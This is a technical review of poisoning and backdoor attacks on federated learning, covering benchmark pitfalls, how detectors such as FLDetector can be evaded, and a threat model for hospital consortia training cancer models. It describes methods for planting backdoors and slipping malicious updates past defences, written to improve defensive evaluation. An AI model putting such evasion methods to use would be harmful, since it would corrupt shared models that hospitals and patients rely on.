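Robustness doesn't account for all of the accuracy gain from private last layers. Toso and colleagues measured accuracy on each client's own kind of data, and each CIFAR-10 client had only two of the ten classes. A private last layer can learn to choose between those two, while a shared model has to consider all ten, so private layers would have an advantage even without an attack. In a test on exam scores from 139 schools, with 20 honest and five malicious clients per round, private last layers reduced the prediction error by 3.5% to 17.7%.

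## Testing an attack or a defence under the stated assumptions

Toso and colleagues' private last layers would probably have raised accuracy even without an attack. Many poisoning experiments have the same problem, because some feature of the set-up produces part of the result. For example, an experimenter who places a malicious client in every round assumes that an attacker could do the same.

Four recent studies look for such features. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 defence papers and tested three of the defences again. (Khan also led the SplitFed study.) Chen and colleagues compared backdoor attacks under ideal and more realistic conditions. *BackFed* compares backdoor attacks and defences under common settings, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, did the same for untargeted attacks as well as backdoors. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation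 of knowledge", a kind of survey in computer security.)

### Six pitfalls in 50 papers

*Decoding FL Defenses* identifies six choices that can make a defence look better or worse than it is.

| Pitfall | How common it is | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| An easy dataset | About 30% use only MNIST | Attacks do little harm even to weak defences |
| Clients with similar data | About 50% | Malicious updates are easier to spot |
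| A slow training method | About 40% | The attacker has more rounds in which to do harm |
| Only small groups of clients | 76% never test cross-device training | Some defences need every client in every round |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | A better attack might succeed |
| Only overall accuracy | 96% | Some clients or classes may suffer much more |

The figure for MNIST is doubtful. In the review's own list, 35 of the 50 papers use MNIST, but only seven (14%) use no other dataset.

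FedSGD is slower than federated averaging. Each client computes a single gradient per round, whereas in federated averaging it trains for longer. An earlier study using FedSGD on MNIST took 2,000 rounds, and an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. With federated averaging, Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered accuracy only to 96%.

### Three defences tested again

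In most of their tests, Khan and colleagues made 20% of the clients malicious and had every client take part in every round. They first tested the trimmed mean against a 2020 attack that pushes each position of the update in the opposite direction to the honest average. The trimmed mean held up well on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the loss reached about 50 points.

The way experimenters divide a dataset among clients also matters. One common method sorts clients into groups and gives each group mostly one class, so clients in the same group have very similar data. Another draws each client's mix of classes at random from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller parameter α makes the mixes differ more. The table shows accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean, at the most uneven setting tested for each method of division.

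| How the data are divided | No attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of similar clients | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 86% | 59% |

Without an attack, the two methods look almost equivalent. Under attack, the trimmed mean lost three times as much accuracy with the random mixes. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's adaptive attack lowered accuracy further, to 51%.

The second defence, FLDetector, predicts each client's next update from its previous one and the latest change in the shared model. It expels clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. It detected every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST.

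Khan and colleagues then designed an attack against FLDetector. Each malicious client sends the update the server predicts, plus a perturbation about as large as the average gap between honest clients' predicted and actual updates. With federated averaging and 20% malicious clients, FLDetector missed all of them on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and FEMNIST, and two-thirds of them on CIFAR-10. With FedSGD, it also expelled between 35% and 62% of the honest clients on every dataset except FEMNIST.

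These results show that an attacker can evade FLDetector, but they don't show whether the attack still damages the model when it does. Khan and colleagues report how many clients FLDetector misclassified, but not how much accuracy the model lost. An update that stays close to the expected one to avoid detection may do less harm.

FedRecover, the third defence, repairs a model after an attack. The server stores every update during training. Once it has identified the malicious clients, it retrains the model without them. It estimates most of the honest clients' new updates from the stored ones instead of asking the clients for them. On MNIST, this raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the original 92%. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the repaired models were 11 and 19 percentage points below the original.

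The most informative test compared FedRecover with training a new model from scratch. On FEMNIST, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy when clients computed a fifth of the updates. Retraining with only the honest clients, for the same number of client-computed updates, reached about 80% and needed no stored history. For MNIST, FedRecover's stored history took up about 200 GB. A defence can therefore repair much of the damage and still perform worse than an alternative that needs less storage.

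Khan and colleagues' own large-scale test has one of the weaknesses they criticise. They trained a language model on posts from about 342,000 users of the website Stack Overflow, with 50 users per round. Plain averaging lost no accuracy when fewer than 2% of users were malicious, and they conclude that it is robust at this scale. But they used the 2020 attack, whose versions target robust rules such as the trimmed mean. An attacker facing a plain average would send an enormous update instead. With 1% of users malicious, about 39% of rounds would include at least one user who could do this.

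### Who takes part, and when

Backdoor studies differ in when the attacker's clients take part. *BackFed* describes three common patterns: all the attackers poison a single round, one attacker appears at fixed intervals, or all of them take part in every round for a while. In its main tests, the server instead draws clients at random, and a malicious client attacks whenever the server picks it.

Selecting clients at random reverses a published result about the distributed backdoor attack (DBA). DBA splits a trigger, such as a pattern of pixels, into pieces, and each malicious client teaches the model one piece. In the original experiments, DBA was more effective than giving every client the whole trigger, but the server selected the attackers together. With random selection and a plain average, DBA's backdoor worked 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for a whole trigger of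 the same size. On FEMNIST, the figures were 0.2% and 65.2%. When the benchmark was rerun under conditions like the original ones, DBA became more effective and lasted longer.

Simultaneous selection is a strong assumption. If four clients hold one piece each and the server draws 10 of 100 clients at random, it selects all four in only about one round in 19,000.

Threat models also often don't state whether the malicious clients all train on the same data. BackFed's tests show that this affects the success of Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed to make a backdoor last after the attacker leaves. When the clients train on different data, their updates point in different directions, and later honest training erases the backdoor more easily. A threat model for such an attack should therefore specify whether malicious clients can share data.

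Chen and colleagues used 100 clients, of which the server drew 10 per round. They varied the malicious share from 1% to 10% and tested six backdoor attacks on images, four of which they also tested on text and tables of records. In the ideal setting, clients had similar data, equal devices and reliable connections. In the practical setting, their data differed, some devices did less training and some updates never arrived. (FEMNIST kept its natural differences between writers in both settings.)

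Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets under ideal conditions, but the results depended much more on the dataset under practical conditions. On Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records, a backdoor based on rare inputs still worked consistently, while DBA, Neurotoxin and model replacement had much lower success rates. Several attacks remained effective on CIFAR-10 and both text datasets. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, DBA succeeded often at one fraction of malicious participants, but accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at that same fraction, so an operator would probably have noticed.

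Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to attackers missing rounds. Their comparison cannot confirm this, because they define the two settings to differ only in data, devices and connections. BackFed's DBA test is better evidence because it changes how the attackers take part.

Some of the instability could also be due to chance. With one malicious client in 100, the attacker takes part in about a tenth of rounds, or about five of the last 50 in a run of 500. The measured success then depends on how recently the server picked that client. Chen and colleagues do not mention repeated runs, omit details such as the triggers and the share of poisoned data, and test no defences.

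### Measuring success over time

A backdoor's success rate can change sharply from one round to the next. If it alternates between 20% and 100% near the end of training, a researcher who reports only the final round will give one of those two figures, although the average is 60%. Chen and colleagues therefore report the average and standard deviation over the last 10% of rounds. In this example, the standard deviation is 40 percentage points.

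BackFed uses three measures. The first is the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of a 300-round attack, and the second is the highest rate in any round. The third is the backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack stops for which it still works more than half the time. The test ends 300 rounds after the attack stops. The table gives results for a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 with 10% of clients malicious.

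| Rule | Last 30 rounds | Highest | Lifespan in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 |
| Median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 100% | 97 |

The median does no better than a plain average over the last 30 rounds, but the model recovers from the backdoor within six rounds under the median, compared with 263 under the average. The robust learning rate is a rule that reverses the change in positions where too few clients agree on its sign. Under this rule, the backdoor worked every time in at least one round and lasted 97 rounds after the attack ended, although the rule looks safest in the first column.

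The backdoor's lifespan also depends on the server's learning rate, η. At a higher rate, the model learns the backdoor faster, but honest clients' updates then erase it sooner.

Combining measures into one score can hide important differences between defences. Zhang and colleagues score a defence by dividing accuracy under attack by accuracy without one, then adding the share of backdoor attempts that fail, so the best possible score is 2. A defence that preserves all the accuracy but lets a quarter of backdoor attempts through scores 1.75, the same as one that blocks every attempt but loses a quarter of the accuracy. A hospital and a keyboard company might not prefer the same one.

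Overall accuracy can hide damage to rare classes. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, leaving the tenth intact. An attack lowered overall accuracy from 68% to 48%, a drop of 20 points, compared with 28 points on the balanced dataset. But average accuracy on the nine rare classes fell from about 48% to 23%, while accuracy on the common class was still 64%.

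### Signs of a faulty test

Errors in code can change a result as much as a bad assumption can. According to *BackFed*, most attacks add the trigger after the software has rescaled the image for the model. A real attacker has to put the trigger in the original image, so these tests allow changes that might be impossible in practice. The published code for Neurotoxin uses the same data to train and test the backdoor. The code for another attack, 3DFed, implements a defence with a mistake that makes it much worse at detecting malicious updates.

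BackFed also corrects the code for A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger. The code allowed trigger values from −2 to 2, but BackFed argues that the correct range is 0 to 1. The attack became much less effective after the correction, though the paper gives no before-and-after figures. Values between −2 and 2 are normal for images rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the error may be in where the code applies the limit rather than in the limit itself.

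Published tables can also reveal problems to a reader who never sees the code:

- A backdoor that works before any poisoning, as BackFed's optimised trigger did.
- A defence that stops the backdoor by stopping the model from learning. Without an attack, the robust learning rate gave an accuracy of 27.9%, compared with 74.8% for the plain average.
- A detector that flags almost everyone. BackdoorIndicator caught at least 99% of malicious updates in three of five attacks on CIFAR-10. But only 11% to 14% of the updates it flagged were malicious, and flagging every update would have given about 15%.
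- Identical results for different attacks. On CIFAR-10, FLDetector caught 20% of malicious updates in all five attacks, and 40% of the updates it flagged were malicious each time. This suggests that its decisions had little to do with what the attackers sent.

On FEMNIST, about 10.5% of the updates that FLDetector flagged were malicious, which is what random flagging would give. Khan and colleagues also found that FLDetector failed on this dataset. They considered it unsuitable for cross-device training because the server rarely has a recent update from each phone to base its prediction on.

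Testing on a second dataset can reverse a ranking. The table shows the share of malicious updates that three of BackFed's detectors caught when the attacker used a fixed trigger.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 26.3% |
| FLAME | 11.5% | 69.4% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 93.7% |

A paper that used only CIFAR-10 would recommend Multi-Krum, and one that used only FEMNIST would recommend DeepSight.

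### Simple attacks and tailored ones

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences, using two datasets, two training methods and two ways of dividing the data, or 2,040 combinations in all. Every client took part in every round. Simple attacks, such as sending random noise or reversing the signs of an update, were among the most harmful on average. This seems to contradict the complaint in *Decoding FL Defenses* that simple attacks are too weak for a serious test.

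The results vary more than that average suggests. The table gives accuracy on MNIST with FedSGD, averaged over the defences. MinSum, another attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, keeps the malicious update close enough to the honest ones to look normal.

| Attack | Clients with similar data | Clients with different data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 93.7% |
| Random noise | 58.0% | 66.2% |
| Reversed signs | 51.5% | 42.3% |
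| *A Little Is Enough* | 88.7% | 31.6% |
| MinSum | 87.9% | 26.0% |

The two subtle attacks did little harm when participants had similar data, but they did far more harm than random noise when the data differed, because they were easier to hide. On CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, however, noise did more harm than MinSum whether the data was similar or different.

An average over many defences also includes weak ones that noise easily defeats. Someone choosing a defence needs to know the worst result for that defence, which may come from a different attack. Simple attacks are therefore worth running alongside tailored ones, but surviving only the simple ones is weak evidence of safety.

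The tailored attacks also need tuning. On CIFAR-10, *A Little Is Enough* lowered average accuracy only from 71.2% to 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues explain that its standard formula produced too small a perturbation there and that an attacker would have to adjust it by hand. The untuned version is therefore a weak test of a defence.

FLTrust was the best defence against untargeted attacks, with an average accuracy of 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10. It was also the only one to average about 80% when clients had different data. But the clean server data it uses came from the same distribution as the clients' data. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's divide-and-conquer filter came second, with 83.3% and 69.8%. The 15 attacks tested did not include the one Choudhary and colleagues used to defeat that filter.

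### Where the studies disagree

The two benchmarks give conflicting results for FLAME. Zhang and colleagues rank it among the best defences against backdoors. On MNIST, backdoors succeeded 22.2% of the time with FLAME and 76.7% with a plain average. In BackFed, a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 succeeded 84.2% of the time with FLAME and 58.2% with a plain average. The dataset does not fully explain the conflict, since Zhang and colleagues also found that FLAME performed well on CIFAR-10. In BackFed, however, only 10 of 100 clients take part in a round and the attack begins after the model's main training, and neither study tests which difference matters.

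The speed of the training method also affects backdoors and untargeted attacks differently. Zhang and colleagues agree with Khan and colleagues that untargeted attacks do more harm with FedSGD, which is a slow method. But most backdoors worked better when clients trained for longer between rounds, because the attacker had more time to teach the model the trigger without damaging its ordinary accuracy. Testing with a fast method therefore makes untargeted attacks less effective and most backdoors more effective.

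The studies also seem to disagree about whether differences between clients' data help the attacker. Khan and colleagues found that such differences made untargeted attacks more harmful. Zhang and colleagues found the same for almost all of their untargeted attacks, but saw no clear trend for backdoors. Chen and colleagues found that backdoors became weaker and less reliable in their practical setting, which changed devices and connections as well as data. The likely reason is that their server used a plain average and did not check for unusual updates, so the attacker gained nothing from differences that would make malicious updates harder to detect.

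The practical setting was also only mildly heterogeneous. Chen and colleagues used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, while both benchmarks used 0.5 and Khan and colleagues used values as low as 0.1. Papers that describe their clients' data only as "heterogeneous" may therefore be testing very different conditions.

### A procedure for testing

1. Fix the assumptions before running anything. Write down N, n and d, how the server picks clients, what it can see and what the attacker knows. Then keep to them, even if the results are disappointing.
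2. Start with one malicious client, a fraction of 1/N, and add more until the defence fails. Let the server pick malicious clients in the same way as honest ones. If it weights updates by data, also test a malicious client with the largest weight that the threat model allows.
3. Run the same training without an attack, with a plain average and with the cheapest alternative, such as starting again without the malicious clients. For a backdoor, measure how often the trigger works on a clean model.
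4. Use an adaptive attack, and tune its strength separately for each dataset. Add a few simple attacks, which sometimes do more harm.
5. Use data that differ between clients as they would in the real system. If no such dataset exists, try several values of α, and include at least one task harder than MNIST.
6. Report the accuracy lost and the backdoor's success rate, averaged over the last tenth of the rounds, with the spread across several runs. Include the worst-affected clients and classes, and continue training after the attack to see whether the model recovers.
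7. Relax the assumptions one at a time and name any that the result would not survive losing. DBA's advantage over a whole trigger depends on the server picking the attackers together, FLTrust needs clean data that resemble the clients' data, and FLDetector needs an attacker who does not know how it makes its predictions.

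## A threat model for hospitals training a cancer-detection model

Khan and colleagues suggest hospitals training a cancer-detection model as a practical setting for SplitFed, but they tested 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The hospital projects described below had between five and 71 sites, few enough that each additional malicious hospital noticeably changes the malicious fraction. A threat model for hospitals should therefore start from how they have organised this kind of training.

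### Consortia that hospitals have built

FeTS (Federated Tumor Segmentation) trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports that the project used data on 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. The sites kept their scans and sent only model updates to a central server. The University of Pennsylvania led the project, according to *OpenFL*, a paper on the open-source software that FeTS used.

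Other projects were smaller. Pati and colleagues mention a breast-cancer project with five sites. NVIDIA's *Medical AI Needs Federated Learning, So Will Every Industry* describes EXAM, in which 20 hospitals on five continents trained a model to predict how much oxygen patients with COVID-19 symptoms would need. NVIDIA and Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, led EXAM. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, tested federated training on the records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals.

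Federated learning suits rare cancers because no single hospital sees many cases. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, a 2026 paper on anal cancer, points out that small patient numbers and wide geographic spread also make ordinary clinical trials difficult.

The organisation that leads a project may not run its server, so a threat model should specify who does and whether that operator is also a participating hospital. If it is, a single break-in could give an attacker control of both a client and the server.

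The threat model should also state what the hospitals exchange. FeTS combined model updates, so a server in the same position could use a median or a filter. Wichmann and colleagues combined parameters for two of their models, but for the third, a random forest, they combined the hospitals' models into an ensemble. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, so the hospitals' forests have no common list of d numbers whose median the server could take.

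FeTS grew in stages:

| Model | Patients | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Public starting model | 231 | 16 |
| Preliminary shared model | 2,471 | 35 |
| Final shared model | 6,314 | 71 |

The preliminary model was much better than the starting model on scans from hospitals that had taken no part in training. The final model was not significantly better than the preliminary one, although it was trained on data from more than twice as many patients. Pati and colleagues note that the preliminary model's errors were already within the range of disagreement between experts' outlines. A consortium with a similar task could therefore begin with the hospitals it has checked most carefully and admit others later, probably without losing much average accuracy. The extra hospitals might help more if the task were harder or if they treated different patients.

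### How many malicious hospitals a rule can tolerate

The table applies the limits derived earlier to four group sizes. Krum's proof requires n > 2m + 2, RandEigen's requires a malicious fraction of at most 1/12, and CAF's requires m below n/2. The last column assumes that each hospital has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year.

| Hospitals | Smallest non-zero malicious fraction | Krum tolerates | RandEigen's proof covers | CAF tolerates | Chance of at least one compromised hospital |
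|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 3 | 0 | 4 | 18% |
| 20 | 5% | 8 | 1 | 9 | 33% |
| 71 | 1.4% | 34 | 5 | 35 | 76% |

RandEigen's proof doesn't cover an attack on a group of ten hospitals, because one malicious hospital is 1/10 of the group, which exceeds the proof's limit of 1/12. The rule may still work there, but the only evidence for that is from the experiments.

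The last column comes from the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the yearly risk for one hospital and n is the number of hospitals. For 20 hospitals and an illustrative p of 2%, it gives 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%. The result would be 10% with p = 0.5% and 64% with p = 5%. If training takes three months and the risk is spread evenly over the year, a yearly risk of 2% gives about a 10% chance that at least one of the 20 hospitals is compromised during training.

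The same assumption gives the number of compromised hospitals to plan for:

| Compromised hospitals out of 20 | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| One | 27% |
| Two | 5% |
| Three or more | 0.7% |

At Khan and colleagues' malicious fraction of 20%, four of these hospitals would be malicious. If break-ins are independent, four or more would happen in the same year about once every 1,700 years.

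The calculation's weakest assumption is that hospitals are compromised independently. Hospitals in a consortium usually run the same training software, so a single flaw or malicious update could expose all of them. The attacker might then control every hospital, which no aggregation rule can withstand. A 2% chance of such a flaw would be more dangerous than 20 separate 2% risks, even though it makes a year with no compromised hospitals more likely. The threat model should cover the shared software separately rather than raise m to allow for it.

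### Whether an attacker could take over a hospital

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical among institutions, partly because of the contracts and professional IT staff described earlier and partly because of the time an attack takes. Model poisoning goes on throughout training, so an intruder would have to stay in a hospital's systems long enough to affect the model. They contrast this with large data breaches, which they describe as short-lived and as letting intruders steal information but not change the infrastructure.

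Several things weaken this argument. Some intruders do more than steal, since ransomware works by changing the victim's files. Shejwalkar and colleagues list ransomware among the more profitable things an attacker could do with hijacked phones. AI agents can now break into computer networks with little human help, so an intrusion needs less skilled labour than it did when they wrote in 2021. An employee with access to the training data could poison it without breaking in.

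How long an intruder needs access also depends on the defence. If the server takes a plain average of the updates, the model-replacement attack described earlier can plant a backdoor with one enlarged update, ideally sent near the end of training. Norm-bounding, which limits the length of updates, forces the attacker to come back round after round, giving the hospital's staff more time to notice. If it is hard to keep access to a hospital for long, that is a reason to use norm-bounding.

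After getting into a hospital's network, an intruder still has to find the computer that trains the model and alter the data or software there without breaking the training run. Easier intrusion doesn't show that anyone would want to do this. An attacker looking for money can encrypt the hospital's records and demand payment, whereas a slightly worse tumour model is difficult to sell. The more likely attackers are people with a particular reason to harm this model, such as a commercial rival or a disgruntled employee.

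Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested data poisoning by the people who supply data to institutions, the set-up described earlier. The poisoning had no effect, even when the server took a plain average of the updates, whether the malicious people were spread evenly across institutions or concentrated in a few.

This reassuring result does not transfer directly to hospitals, partly because the datasets contained handwriting, everyday photographs and shopping records. Patients also don't label their own scans, so the more relevant attacker is a staff member who can change many patients' labels at once. That corresponds to the concentrated case, in which one institution's data are entirely bad. Such an institution is 2% of the clients in Shejwalkar and colleagues' example with 50 institutions, but 5% in a group of 20 hospitals and 20% in a group of five.

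A consortium that weights hospitals by their number of scans should cap the weights before relying on this result. Suppose 50 institutions have 50 users each, and all the users of one institution supply 100 times the usual amount of data, as the test assumed for malicious users. If the server weighted institutions by data, that institution would have 5,000/7,450 of the weight, or 67%.

Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, arguing that federated learning is particularly vulnerable to poisoning. Neither the server nor the developers can look at the hospitals' data, so they have fewer ways to notice that something is wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a systematic review which found that few medical studies had the server authenticate hospitals before accepting their updates. Without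 authentication, an attacker might be able to send updates in a hospital's name without entering the hospital.

Neither side cites a documented attack on a working medical consortium. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue from the cost and the legal risk, while Hatherley and colleagues cite attacks that researchers designed. A lack of known cases would be weak evidence of safety, because FeTS shows that bad data from a hospital can go unnoticed until training is over.

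### A real hospital with wrong labels

One FeTS participant, Site 48, trained on scans with incorrect tumour outlines. This was a mistake, but it had the same form as data poisoning by one of 71 clients.

The project monitored the shared model's Dice coefficient on scans that each site had set aside. This score measures how well the predicted outline overlaps the reference outline and equals 1 for a perfect match. Pati and colleagues could correct only the data problems that noticeably lowered the overall score during training. They found subtler ones afterwards by looking for sites whose own scores were unusually low. Site 48's low scores suggested that the model was learning nothing from its data, even though the overall score did not drop.

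This is useful evidence that a large group can tolerate one site's bad labels. But the errors were not designed to do harm, and one site in 71 is a smaller share than one in 20.

The method Pati and colleagues used to find Site 48 would also work less well against an attacker, because it relied on the site honestly reporting its low scores. A malicious hospital could train on false labels and report normal scores, and the server would have no scans from that hospital to check them against.

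False scores could also distort the choice of the final model. Pati and colleagues used scores from all sites to shortlist versions of the model, then compared the shortlisted versions on a central test set. If 20 hospitals have equal weight, one false report can shift an average Dice score by up to 0.05. That could easily decide between versions, since the two kinds of final model they compared differed by less than 3%. The central test set protected the final comparison but not the shortlist.

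The FeTS project gathered 332 test cases in one place from six hospitals that took no part in training. It also had the public scans behind its starting model. A trusted dataset for a rule such as FLTrust is therefore possible for at least one cancer, although Abed and colleagues argue that hospitals can hardly assemble shared data for checking updates because patients' records cannot leave the institutions. A hospital whose scanners or patients are missing from the dataset might still get low trust scores.

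### Experiments on tissue images and heartbeats

*ASMR* (Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) simulated ten clients that learned to classify images of colorectal tissue into nine types, including tumour. The 100,000 images came from 86 slides of human tissue. Each client received an equal share of the training images, and training lasted 12 rounds.

Some clients were malicious and others were faulty. The malicious ones added random noise to their models or reversed the direction of their updates. The faulty ones trained on images with simulated laboratory defects, such as grease spots or blood cells covering the tissue. With three such clients and no defence, the defects lowered the shared model's accuracy by 50% to 60%, while the noise lowered it by 20% to 30%.

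Konstantin and colleagues first had three clients send bad updates in every round. They then gave four clients a 75% chance each of sending a bad update in any round, which kept the average at three. Multi-Krum always excluded exactly three clients, while ASMR, the defence they propose, determined the number automatically. The table shows the final accuracy.

| Problem | Multi-Krum, always three | Multi-Krum, three on average | ASMR, always three | ASMR, three on average |
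|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 92.6% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Reversed updates | 93.3% | 13.8% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| Defective images | 93.1% | 62.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| A mixture | 92.8% | 79.8% | 90.0% | 90.1% |

Multi-Krum did very well when its assumption about the number of bad updates was exactly right, but sometimes failed completely when it was right only on average. All four unreliable clients send bad updates in 0.75⁴ = 32% of rounds, and Multi-Krum then accepts at least one of them. The probability of this happening at least once in 12 rounds is 99%. The value of m in a threat model must therefore be a maximum. A larger m would not have restored Krum's guarantee here, because its proof does not cover four malicious hospitals out of ten.

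ASMR works as follows:

1. The server measures the angle between every pair of clients' models.
2. It gives each client an outlier score, which is high if the client is further from the rest than they are from one another.
3. It sorts the scores, finds the largest gap between neighbouring ones and excludes every client above the gap.

ASMR needs no estimate of m, but it has a serious disadvantage for hospitals. It excludes at least one client even when every client is honest, because sorted scores always have a largest gap unless they are all equal.

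Suppose three hospitals are at a distance of 0.1 from one another and a fourth is at 0.3 from each of them. ASMR's formula gives the first three a score of 0.85 and the fourth 1.8, so the server excludes the fourth. The scores depend only on the ratios between distances, so the server would also exclude the fourth hospital if the distances were 0.001 and 0.003, even though all four would be in almost perfect agreement.

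The experiments could hardly have revealed this, because at least one client sent a bad update in almost every round and the honest clients had very similar data. Konstantin and colleagues say that ASMR still needs testing on data that differ between clients. They also assume that malicious clients do not cooperate.

In Ismail and Shukla's heartbeat experiment, two malicious clients out of five ruined a SplitFed model by giving all their recordings the same label. In one of the subtler attacks, the malicious clients relabelled only the type of heartbeat that the model recognised best. With two malicious clients and the earlier of the two cuts, overall accuracy fell from 88.9% to 83.2%, a loss that a hospital might attribute to difficult data.

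The results for individual types were much worse. Under this attack, the model recognised only 15% of one type, down from 99%. The exact figures may be unreliable, because they fit an overall accuracy of 83.2% only if at least two-thirds of the test recordings were of a single type. But the pattern is plausible, and a cancer model that failed this way could miss most tumours of one kind.

### Why an honest hospital can look like an attacker

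Hospitals differ in their patients, machines and staff. Hatherley and colleagues note that dentistry alone uses more than 100 models of CT scanner, whose images differ in contrast, noise and sharpness. A first-year resident may label the scans at one hospital, while several experienced doctors agree on each label at another. These differences affect what a model learns. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, a paper on a competition based on FeTS, reports that models perform poorly at new hospitals whose imaging devices and patients differ from those in the training data.

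A hospital's update reflects both patterns shared across all the hospitals and patterns specific to its own patients. Early in training, the shared part is large, so most honest updates point in a similar direction. Later, the model has learned most of the shared patterns, and the updates mainly reflect differences between the hospitals.

At the very end, honest updates have to disagree. If the average update is zero, the model has stopped moving, but the individual updates need not be zero. Three hospitals might send +0.2, +0.1 and −0.3. More generally, suppose 20 updates have the same length L and add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is then

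0 = 20 × L² + 380 × (average product of two different updates)

because there are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs. The average product is −L²/19, so the average cosine of the angle between two honest updates is −1/19, or about −0.05. Honest hospitals on average point slightly away from one another, even if nobody's data are unusual. A defence that looks for updates pointing the wrong way therefore has the least to go on when the model is nearly finished.

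A hospital with unusual patients stands out even more. Suppose it is the only one that treats a certain rare tumour, which the shared model mistakes for healthy tissue. Its update will push the model towards classifying some healthy-looking tissue as cancerous. A malicious hospital that relabelled healthy scans as cancer could send a very similar update. The server cannot distinguish the two hospitals using only their updates, because they differ in whether their labels are true.

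### What wrongful exclusion costs

Abed and colleagues' experiment with colon tissue, described earlier, shows how often this happens. They compared PoCQ with VBFL and LBFL, two older systems without a central server. In both older systems, other clients retrain the model they are checking and judge it by its accuracy on their own data. Each run had 16 honest clients and four malicious ones, with different mixes of tissue. The table gives totals for five runs, one for each attack.

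| System | Malicious clients excluded at some point | Honest clients excluded at some point |
|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 8 of 20 | 4 of 80 |
| VBFL | 12 of 20 | 25 of 80 |
| LBFL | 12 of 20 | 42 of 80 |

VBFL and LBFL caught more attackers, but most of the clients they excluded were honest. A validator's data reflect its own mix of tissue, so a good update from a client with a different mix can lower accuracy on that data. Without any attack, LBFL rejected 81% of honest updates and VBFL 10%, compared with 0.5% for PoCQ. These figures come from PoCQ's designers, although they gave VBFL and LBFL the most lenient settings at which the two systems could still train.

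Rejecting honest updates can reduce accuracy slightly or substantially. Without an attack, accuracy was 77.6% with the plain average, 76.9% with VBFL, 71.0% with LBFL and only 45.5% with Krum, which learns from one client per round. Krum reached 69.5% when the clients had similar data. Much of its loss therefore came from ignoring clients with different tissue.

Average accuracy can also hide a large loss for some patients. Suppose 20 hospitals have equal numbers of patients, and one treats a type of tumour that the others never see. If excluding that hospital from training lowers the model's accuracy on its patients from 80% to 40%, this alone lowers the average over all patients by only two points. Hatherley and colleagues raise this as a question of fairness, since a hospital may contribute as much work as the others and benefit less.

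One proposed remedy is to give more influence to hospitals where the model makes the most errors. This could help a hospital with unusual patients, but a malicious hospital could also gain influence by reporting a high error rate or by using false labels to produce one.

Small hospitals may lose the most when a filter wrongly rejects honest updates. Wichmann and colleagues measured how much federated training improved on a model that each hospital trained alone, using the AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. The average gain was 0.06 for a neural network but only 0.002 for a simpler statistical model. The substantial gains were mostly in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. An update from a small hospital also varies more by chance, because it depends on fewer patients, so a filter is more likely to mistake it for an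 attack.

An excluded hospital can still benefit from the collaboration if it can use the finished model. In FeTS, the final model outlined the operable part of the tumour 27% better than the starting model at hospitals that took no part in training. On the participants' own reserved scans, the improvement was 33%. The two groups had different patients, so the gap is not a precise measure of the benefit of taking part. Still, the results suggest that a fairly typical hospital can gain a lot from other hospitals' data, though a hospital with patients unlike anyone else's has less reason to expect this.

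Since attackers are rare, even an accurate filter will mostly flag honest hospitals. Suppose each hospital has a 2% chance of being malicious, and a filter catches 90% of malicious hospitals and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The chance that a flagged hospital is malicious is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27%

Nearly three out of four flagged hospitals would be honest. A keyboard company with millions of phones can ignore a flagged phone, but a consortium of 20 hospitals can call the flagged hospital. FeTS staff saw labelling errors in a small shared sample of scans from Site 48. A consortium could agree in advance that a flagged hospital will provide such a sample, either with patients' consent or with identifying information removed.

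### The completed threat model

The table gives a threat model for 20 hospitals that train a network to find cancer on scans. Another group would have different numbers, but a complete threat model needs an entry in every row.

| Question | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Who takes part? | N = n = 20 named hospitals, all in every round |
| Who attacks? | An employee or an intruder at a participating hospital |
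| What does the attacker want? | To lower accuracy by a few points, or to plant a backdoor linked to one make of scanner |
| What does the attacker know? | The shared model in every round, the server's rule and the data of the hospitals it controls, but no honest hospital's update |
| What can the attacker change? | Labels, images and updates, as often as it likes |
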